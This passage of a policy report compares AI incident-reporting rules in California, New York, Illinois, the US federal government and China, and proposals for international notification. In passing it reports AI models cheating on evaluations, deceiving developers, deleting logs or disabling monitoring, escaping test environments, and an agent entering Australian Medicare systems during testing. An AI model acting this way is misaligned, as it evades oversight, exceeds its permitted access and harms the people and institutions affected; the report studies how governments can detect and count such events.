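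Some of the bill's supporters thought the condition missed the point of reporting a theft. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told SF Public Press that anyone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute argued that a theft should alarm the authorities because it makes later injuries possible. This is a strong objection, because police who learned of a stolen model only after an attack would have lost their chance to prevent it.

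The same law's whistleblower chapter keeps a wider definition of "critical safety incident". It includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage, and it covers foundation models below the computing threshold. But this chapter determines which employees are protected, not what their employer must report. A company's safety staff may therefore be responsible for managing "critical safety incidents" that the company is not legally required to report.

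### Who must report

SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents. The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Law firms disagree about who must report. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) assigns the duty to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, while ZwillGen writes that all frontier developers must report.

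ZwillGen is right. CounselStack's copy of the section containing the duty uses "frontier developer" for incident reports and "large frontier developer" for confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, so the difference looks deliberate. The Assembly committee's September analysis also refers to reports by "any frontier model developer".

The confusion probably comes from the penalties. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller company that trained a qualifying model would have to report but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Its safety staff could still tell the Attorney General, because the law forbids the company from retaliating against them.

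Few companies are in either group. In September 2025, SF Public Press identified only five that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few reporting, one company with a cautious legal department could double the state's incident count.

Hospitals, employers and other deployers have no duties under SB 53, so they don't have to tell even the developer about an incident. Members of the public may report incidents, an idea that came from the expert group Newsom convened after his veto. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models.

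Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 has no exemption for testing before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its deployment, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The text also does not limit reporting to harm that occurs in California, so a covered developer would presumably have to tell Cal OES about a qualifying incident in Australia. California's total would therefore cover incidents around the world involving a handful of companies' models, while an EU member state's total under Article 73 would cover incidents on its own territory.

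### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have also adopted the term "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena write that all three laws define it identically, and Fischer and Presta describe the definitions as essentially the same. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days.

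New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act. The bill awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in September 2025 covered the theft or escape of a model, loss of control, unauthorised use and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. These events were reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told SF Public Press that this could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. The theft of a model's weights, for example, could have met that test on the day it happened. New York has since adopted California's definition, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are misleading about what companies must report from January 2027.

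From then on, largely the same companies will report to three states under the same definition, so adding up the three totals will count some incidents three times. Comparing the totals could still be useful. If Illinois received six reports and California two, the wording of the definition could not explain the difference, and researchers would have to look at deadlines, enforcement or how each office interpreted the definition.

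### A federal standard in place of California's

Under SB 53, Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document for developers to follow instead of the state's own reporting rules. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant for as long as it does. A developer that then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

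Because guidance documents qualify, a developer could make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself under California law. OpenAI had argued in a letter to Newsom that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The law accepts only federal ones, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not replace a report to Cal OES.

The federal standard does not have to require any reports to California. If every developer switched to it, California's count of reported incidents could fall to zero while the number of incidents stayed the same.

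The Assembly committee thought that this clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 itself is too weak to serve as one, partly because the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A low count could therefore mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies concealed them.

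### The federal government's demand for disclosure

Federal law has no general requirement to report AI incidents. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found only rules that apply to many kinds of companies. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and some federal statutes cover breaches in healthcare and finance. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may not have to disclose it under any of these rules.

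On 9 October 2026, the White House told companies to disclose such incidents anyway, shortly after Anthropic reported its model's visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full response of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this a national security obligation and "not optional".

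The legal basis for this demand is weak. The statement cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that it left unclear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but a company's promise in such a document is not a statutory duty. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an agent's escape.

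Companies may comply anyway. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposal to require government approval for each advanced model would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has good reason to answer their questions about its previous model.

The demand is also too vague to produce a meaningful count. The statement does not define an incident, set a severity threshold or say how soon "immediately" is. Taken literally, it could cover any wrong answer from a chatbot. One company might report every anomaly and another only the cases that reached the police, so a federal total would mainly reflect how each company interpreted "incident". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official the task force put in charge of the reporting process, would have to settle these points before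 the count could be useful.

A week after the demand, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that are more precise. They continue work that the administration's AI Action Plan had assigned to NIST (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides). The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent compromises its operator's limits by acting without instructions, and a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

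Whether an event counts as a control incident depends on its cause as well as its effect. Hoefer explains that an agent's actions do not count if the main cause was an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger without any prompting, that is probably a control incident, but if the stranger tricked the agent into sending it, it is a cybersecurity matter. Investigators often need time to determine which happened, so an early count could misclassify many events.

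The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. Companies can share incidents and near misses with all three agencies. An event can be a control incident without injury, deception or an increase in catastrophic risk, so the federal definition covers many events that SB 53 does not, although nobody has to report them.

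Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would probably cover much of what SB 53 leaves out of its deception category, because companies would have to report the attempt itself.

Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. If one passed with its own reporting duty, a company might have to report the same event to the federal government and three states.

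### How narrow should the threshold be?

The main argument for a narrow threshold is that it keeps the burden low. The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Wiener defended the bill in the Assembly as "very light touch". An injury threshold is also fairly easy to apply, because a company usually knows whether an accident hurt someone, and the Attorney General can prove that it did.

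A low threshold could also produce many false alarms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. If companies had to report every attempt by a model to get round monitoring, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports about failed tricks in coding tests. It has to review every report from a developer and might overlook a serious one.

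This is a good reason to filter reports of deception, but it does not justify the harm condition for stolen weights. The theft of a model is easy to distinguish from routine cheating on a test, so reports of thefts would add few false alarms. They would also take little work, since a report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use. The EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, requires nine kinds of information.

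Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires companies to have information about an incident before they report it, when the purpose of incident reporting "is to produce that information". To decide whether a deception shows increased catastrophic risk, someone has to find out how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had and whether it tried to hide what it did. Under SB 53, the company investigates these questions alone and reports only if it decides that the incident qualifies, so a company that investigates less will find less to report. The categories that depend on harm have a different flaw, since a government is very unlikely to need a developer's report to learn that 50 people have died.

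The law lets a developer keep investigating after the first report and file an amended one. This helps only when the developer already believes that the incident qualifies.

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. They would add events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a safety or security failure. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, a company could send a simple notice and provide the details later. The narrow categories in today's laws would then apply only to more demanding disclosures.

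They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition as the technology changes. California's legislature did the opposite when it removed the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. SB 53 schedules no review of the definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, nevertheless concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

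Governments would learn more about each event under the wider definition, but counts could become less consistent because whether an event is "unexpected" depends on what the company expected. A developer with a pessimistic safety team might consider an escape attempt routine, while a more optimistic competitor might report the same behaviour as unexpected. The July 2025 wording on weight theft would have avoided this problem, because a company only had to establish that someone had gained unauthorised access to the weights.

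## China's graded cybersecurity incidents

China's main reporting rules leave companies less room for such judgements, at least on paper, because they grade incidents largely by numbers, such as how many people's data leaked or how many minutes a power grid was down. The rules are part of cybersecurity law, and none of their 14 articles mentions AI. They apply to AI developers in the same way as to banks or online shops.

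China still had no unified national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), so there was no general statute that could contain a dedicated duty to report AI incidents. China does not appear to have issued a national rule devoted to AI incidents in 2026 either, though a ministry could still add a reporting duty to rules for one kind of AI service.

The duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Before the law's 2026 amendment, Article 25 required network operators to start their emergency plan, take remedial measures and report to the authorities when an event endangered network security. The text of the article, reproduced in the Beijing Public Security Bureau's penalty guide *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, required them to report "in accordance with provisions" that it did not contain. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet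 regulator, issued detailed provisions in September 2025 as the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the Measures create no new substantive obligations, since the main duties were already in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

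### Who reports, and what an incident is

The measures apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns, manages or provides services through a network in China. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network as almost any system of computers that collects, stores, transmits or processes information. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun therefore expects a wide range of businesses to qualify, whatever their industry (*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*). Foreign companies that serve users in China also qualify. In China, unlike in California, a hospital or pharmacy chain that uses AI may therefore have to report an incident itself.

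A company that develops a model does not necessarily operate the network it runs on. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights and a hospital in Brazil runs a copy on its own server. If the server fails, the laboratory has no incident on its own network and the hospital is outside China, so China's reporting rules may not cover the failure. This gap could be large, because Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

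The CAC's official questions and answers, which appear in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and also has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action, a vulnerability, a defect in software or hardware, or a natural disaster.

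The definition's wide range of causes matters for AI because many AI failures involve no attacker. The second part of the definition narrows it. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) interprets this part as limiting the measures to incidents that affect the public interest, so a break-in that affects only the company may not qualify.

### The four levels

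An annex to the measures grades incidents as particularly major, major, relatively large or general. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the annex in full. The table gives the main numerical thresholds for the top three levels. An incident generally qualifies for a level if it reaches any one of that level's thresholds.

| Criterion | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
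|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Outage of its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| People whose essential services or daily life suffer | 100,000, or 30% of a city's population | 1 million, or 50% of a city's population | 10 million, or 50% of a province's population |
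| Outage of important government or news websites | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Views of harmful content after an attacker alters a website or platform | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

General incidents are those below these levels that still pose "a certain threat" or have a certain impact, and they have no numerical threshold.

The annex also includes criteria without numerical thresholds. An incident is relatively large if it exposes "important data", a legal category of sensitive data, and seriously threatens national security and social stability. A final clause covers any other incident that poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. This clause gives companies and officials considerable discretion, so the grading is less mechanical than it appears from the table.

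None of China's criteria is based on deaths or injuries, while the EU and California definitions include both. An accident that killed three people would reach the threshold only under the final clause or because of its other effects, such as a power cut. A failure that stopped a city's payment system for ten minutes could be reportable even if nobody suffered lasting harm, provided the system counted as critical infrastructure.

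The English-language sources disagree on some points that would affect a count. Morgan Lewis gives the threshold for a major incident as 10 million people losing essential services, while Latham & Watkins gives it as 1 million. The lower figure is more plausible because it fits the tenfold steps between levels, whereas the higher one would make the threshold the same as for a particularly major incident.

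Translations of the levels also vary. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* uses "major" for the lowest reportable level, which Morgan Lewis calls "relatively large". A researcher who combined figures from the two translations could put a leak affecting 1 million people in the same category as one affecting 10 million.

A more important disagreement is whether companies must report general incidents, the lowest level. Latham & Watkins conclude that they technically must, because the reporting periods do not depend on severity. Zhong Lun and Morgan Lewis say that the duty starts at the relatively large level. They have the better argument, since Article 4 of the measures, in China Law Library's translation, requires operators to grade an incident first and report it if it falls into one of the top three levels. The official questions and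 answers do not mention this condition when describing the duty, which may explain the confusion. If cautious companies followed the broader reading, the CAC would receive many reports of general incidents, while other companies would not report theirs.

The thresholds also changed before the measures took effect. The CAC's 2023 draft of the annex, *网络安全事件分级指南*, classed a complete outage of critical infrastructure as "relatively large" only if it lasted 30 minutes, and the final version lowered this to ten. An AI failure that shut down such a system for 20 minutes would therefore be reportable now, although descriptions based on the draft suggest otherwise.

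### A leak of 1.2 million chatbot users' records

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot, and a configuration error lets strangers download the names, phone numbers and conversations of 1.2 million users. The rules cover the leak because the company operates a network in China and the error has harmed the data in its system. Because the leak affects between 1 million and 10 million people, it is a "relatively large" incident. The company would have to notify the provincial office of the CAC within four hours, even though nobody has been physically harmed and even if there is no evidence that anyone has misused the records.

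The annex generally treats a leak on this scale as relatively large, whether or not it causes further damage. So the company could argue only weakly that a leak with no known victims has not affected the country, society or the economy.

The threshold is a number of people, so 1.2 million conversations from 300,000 users would not meet it. The annex refers to the personal information of "citizens", so if a leak affected 1.2 million users and 300,000 of them were foreigners, the company might claim that only 900,000 people counted. It is also unclear whether data has "leaked" if the database was open to strangers but the company can't tell from its logs whether anyone copied the data.

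A smaller leak may still be reportable under other rules. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify the authorities of leaks of personal information and sets no minimum number of people. The industry ministry, MIIT, also has a separate four-level trial plan for data security emergencies in its sectors, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. Its definition includes harm to the lawful rights of an individual or organisation, even without a wider effect on society. Twelve separate leaks, each of 100,000 people's data, could therefore produce no reports under the CAC's personal information threshold but count as twelve incidents under another set of rules.

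Companies have good reason to report a leak once they identify it. Zhong Lun warns that failing to report could also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, under which fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The measures set heavier penalties if late, false or missing reports lead to serious harm. A company may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time.

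The report might not reveal that the case involved AI. It must identify the affected organisation and system, describe the incident and its impact, and give the likely cause, but it has no required item on AI. If the CAC published a national total of reportable incidents, the chatbot leak would look the same as the theft of a shoe shop's customer list, and readers could not tell how many incidents involved AI.

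### Which AI failures are cybersecurity incidents

A break-in at an AI company's servers is the clearest case, though it must still meet a threshold. Theft of model weights is harder to grade. Weights are data, but officials would have to decide whether they are "important data" and whether their theft threatens national security. The economic loss is also hard to measure because the company still has its own copy. If the model cost 200 million yuan to train, counting the whole amount as a loss would put the theft in the highest level, while counting only the 2 million yuan spent on the investigation would leave it below the reporting threshold.

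Accidents without an attacker can also qualify. If an AI agent deletes a retailer's order database and causes a direct loss of 8 million yuan, the incident qualifies because a software failure has damaged data and a business application, and the loss exceeds 5 million yuan. It is less clear whether a long chatbot outage would qualify. The list of affected services includes water, electricity, medical care and shopping, followed by other aspects of work and daily life. That last category could cover a chatbot that 100,000 people rely on for their jobs, but the annex does not specify whether it does.

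Harmful advice from a chatbot fits the definition much less well. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to combine two medicines and the user dies, but the servers worked normally and no data was lost or altered. A lawyer might argue that a defect had damaged the "business application" because it gave a dangerous answer. This reading would stretch the definition, which requires harm to the application, and the death would still not meet any numerical threshold.

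The pharmacy software's misprinted dose comes closer to counting as a cybersecurity incident, because the defect corrupted the data on the label, but one patient's death would probably not raise it to the "relatively large" grade. The discriminatory hiring tool may violate other Chinese laws, but it leaves the network and its data intact.

A model that deceives its developer may also fall outside the measures. Giving a false account of its reasoning does not by itself harm a system or its data. There is a stronger argument that deleting logs or disabling monitoring software does, but the incident would still have to be serious enough. Only the final clause of the annex is likely to cover such an incident, and the company makes the first assessment of whether it does.

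The CAC does regard such behaviour as a security risk. In September 2026 its official Wang Lihong listed five groups of AI risks, one of which included agents that had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems (Taiyuan News, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Officials might therefore apply the final clause to a serious loss of control. But Wang's remarks did not change the legal definition, and a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report an escape that caused no damage.

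If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim has suffered the cybersecurity incident. The agent's developer may have nothing to report if its own systems are unharmed. China would then count the attack under the victim, who might not name the model in its report. If the victim were abroad, China might not count the attack at all.

A separate regulation on network data security, in effect since January 2025, requires some hazards to be reported. According to Latham & Watkins, it covers defects and vulnerabilities in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest, even if they have not yet caused damage. A flaw that let strangers read a chatbot's conversations could qualify before anyone exploited it. A model's tendency to deceive is harder to describe as a security defect, although a broad reading might include it.

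### What the AI-specific documents add

The most important AI-specific duty is in China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which are binding and took effect in August 2023. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rule has no numerical severity threshold, so in principle one prohibited answer triggers the duty. The 2023 provisions on deep synthesis, which cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, contain a similar duty for unlawful and harmful information.

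Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or pornographic, among other categories. It also mentions false and harmful information. Dangerous medical advice might count as the latter, so it would be more likely to be reported under these rules than under the cybersecurity measures. But the authorities would then treat the advice as prohibited content, whether or not anyone had followed it. A count of such reports would mostly measure how much unlawful content companies found, and each report could add equally to the total regardless of the harm involved.

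The two sets of rules overlap when an attacker is involved. If someone hacks a chatbot platform and makes it spread prohibited material, the event can qualify as a relatively large cybersecurity incident once the material reaches 10,000 views. If the chatbot produces the same material without an attack, that criterion does not apply, but the content rules do. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not normally apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

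Other AI documents are voluntary. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued emergency response guidance for generative AI services. Providers can use it to prepare for incidents, but as a practice guide it does not by itself create a legal duty to report them.

The committee also published a new version of its general AI framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control among its principles, and has appendices on grading AI risks and managing the risks of agents. A risk grade differs from an incident grade because a system can remain high-risk for years without causing harm.

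The framework asks companies to improve their emergency procedures to detect, locate and deal with problems, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same coverage, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said industry bodies could pass information about incidents to customers and security firms. This could help other companies avoid the same failure, but would not produce an official count.

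Chinese researchers are also working on more specific tools. Five pieces of AI safety research released at a Shanghai forum in July 2026 together covered technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans (Wang and Gao, 2026, in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*). This research did not oblige companies to report anything.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has more legal weight but adds little on incidents. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, describes the article as a statement of principle that imposes no direct legal obligation on most companies. The amendment therefore gives regulators a basis for future AI rules, but it does not define an AI incident or specify when a developer must report one.

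### The planned AI law

A future AI law could go further. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November, commission official Wang Ruomeng repeated the promise and announced plans for safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's account gives no date for a draft.

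Wang also said that developers and operators should actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng. If the legislature made this a duty, it could cover many events that the 2025 measures leave out, including dangerous behaviour during testing. The published accounts do not specify who would receive the disclosures, how severe an event would have to be, or whether companies would face penalties for failing to disclose.

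At the same press conference, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international one. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) quotes a call for countries to coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and responses. China and the United States had agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

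## Proposals for notifying other countries of AI incidents

The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up would carry notices between their governments. The laws described so far instead require a company to report to an authority that oversees it. None of them requires American or Chinese officials to pass a report to a foreign government, or EU officials to pass one outside the EU.

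In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

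A report to California might not have reached Australia either. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law's list of recipients does not include foreign governments. Australia would have depended on U.S. federal officials to pass on the warning.

### Why these notices need a different threshold

If a government forwarded every report it receives, most would be useless abroad. For example, if a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in one city and nobody uses it elsewhere, a foreign regulator has no action to take.

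Raising the severity threshold would not solve this problem. If an AI system used by only one local waterworks makes 60 people ill, the incident is grave, but other countries can do little about it. An AI agent that enters a foreign power company's network may hurt nobody, yet that country's government needs to know within hours. The threshold for notifying other governments should therefore depend on whether the incident has affected or could affect another country.

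Requiring an effect in another country would exclude a smaller share of AI incidents than of radiation incidents, because a popular AI model has users almost everywhere. If governments had to notify other countries of any fault in such a model, the developer's government would have to warn most of the world about trivial errors. A workable threshold needs a minimum level of harm as well as an effect abroad.

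Rival military powers might also need to notify each other of harmless AI incidents, because one side could mistake such an incident for an attack. According to experts cited by Baptista and Chen (2026) in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

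### The nuclear model

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September.

Under Article 1, a state must notify others if an accident meets three conditions:

- it involves one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or the transport of radioactive waste
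- it releases radioactive material or is likely to
- the release has crossed a border or may cross one, and could matter for radiological safety in another state

The state must "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also notify the agency. The convention sets no deadline in hours. The first notice covers the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly provide information that helps others limit the consequences.

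The convention also sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant for another country, so the state where the accident happened judges this first. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although Article 3 lets them do so.

An AI treaty could copy the condition about borders fairly easily. The list of facilities would be harder to copy because a reactor stays in one place, while anyone can run a downloaded model on their own computers. Negotiators would have to decide whether the developer's country or the user's country should send the notice.

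### The health model

The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, use a more detailed test. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are notifiable even if there is only one case. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
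4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The 24 hours start once officials have assessed the event, which they should do within 48 hours if it is urgent. Up to three days can therefore pass between the first report to national officials and the notice to the WHO without anyone missing a deadline.

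Suppose an AI treaty used the same questions, and the pharmacy software from the earlier example killed a patient with a tenfold dose. The death is serious and the fault is unexpected, so those two answers would be enough to require a notice even if no other country used the software. Such caution makes sense for a disease because nobody may yet know how it spreads. An AI treaty would probably have to require a yes to the question about international spread. It would also have to redefine "spread", for example as the faulty version running in other countries.

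The Medicare breach did limited harm, but it was unusual and had already reached another country, so it would qualify on the second and third questions. A breach that injures nobody is unlikely to be reportable under SB 53. The health test can therefore identify events that matter abroad but fall below a domestic threshold based on injuries.

The regulations also ask countries to tell the WHO about some health risks they discover outside their own territory. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because the country with the best information may not be the one where the incident happened. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a Chinese model, Kimi, that sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In such a case, the American side might know about the leak before China did.

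### What the AI proposals leave blank

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents. According to Baptista and Chen, one government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

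The idea came out of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The same problem arises with the word "incident", but Baptista and Chen's account gives no definition, severity threshold or deadline. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

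Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers another military precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. They operate around the clock and exchange short messages in set formats, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks a set format for messages about AI could force governments to work out technical and organisational questions in advance. Her main example of a catastrophic risk is an AI agent that breaks into a rival's critical infrastructure, but she does not derive a definition or threshold from it.

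Al-Sayed also identifies a flaw in the comparison with arms control treaties, under which governments report on their own missiles. The most advanced AI belongs to private companies, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. A government can't warn another about an incident that its companies have concealed from it, so she considers a channel for such warnings pointless unless states also regulate the companies.

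In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a more precise scheme for reporting within a country. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a threat such as large-scale cyberattacks. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document. The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

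Suppose the company's case claims that its model can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. If the model does help such a person do this, the company must report it, even if the person has not attacked anyone, so the definition includes near misses. But the definition would be difficult for governments to use with each other, because a foreign government would not know what the company had claimed, and a company that claimed less would have fewer incidents. The scheme also covers only models in public use, so it would have missed the Medicare breach if the model was not yet public.

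The US government made its own proposal on 20 September 2026. After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how it would work.

| Treaty or proposal | Notifiable event | Severity threshold | Deadline | Recipient |
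|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, 1986 | Accident with an actual or likely radioactive release | Possible significance for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the IAEA |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Listed disease, or an event that passes the four-question test | Yes to two of four questions; none for certain diseases | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
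| Jiang's hotline | AI incident, not defined | Blank | Blank | The other country's military |
| Al-Sayed's use of the 1987 model | AI incident, not defined | Blank | Blank | The other government's centre |
| Ortega's scheme | Event that weakens a claim in a national security case | No minimum harm | 24 hours after discovery | The company's own government |
| US proposal of September 2026 | AI incident, not defined | Could threaten national security | Blank | The other government |

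Only one AI proposal in the table has both a definition and a deadline, and it does not involve another country. Governments could use a common reporting format, such as the OECD's, to standardize what a notice contains, but they would still have to agree on when to send one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China made an earlier attempt at such a channel, holding talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

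Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 and formally established it in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. According to the White House, the countries agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese announcement is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents".

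If the White House uses "super intelligence" (SI) only for advanced systems, a fault in an ordinary medical device would be an AI incident under the Chinese text but might not be an SI incident under the American one. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

The agreement also left the notification procedure open. Brown reports that Bessent told Axios a week later that he still planned to propose a process and thought Beijing would agree. The talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological threats. These topics suggest which events the Americans have in mind, but officials could not tell from them whether to report, for example, an agent that escaped a test and did no damage.

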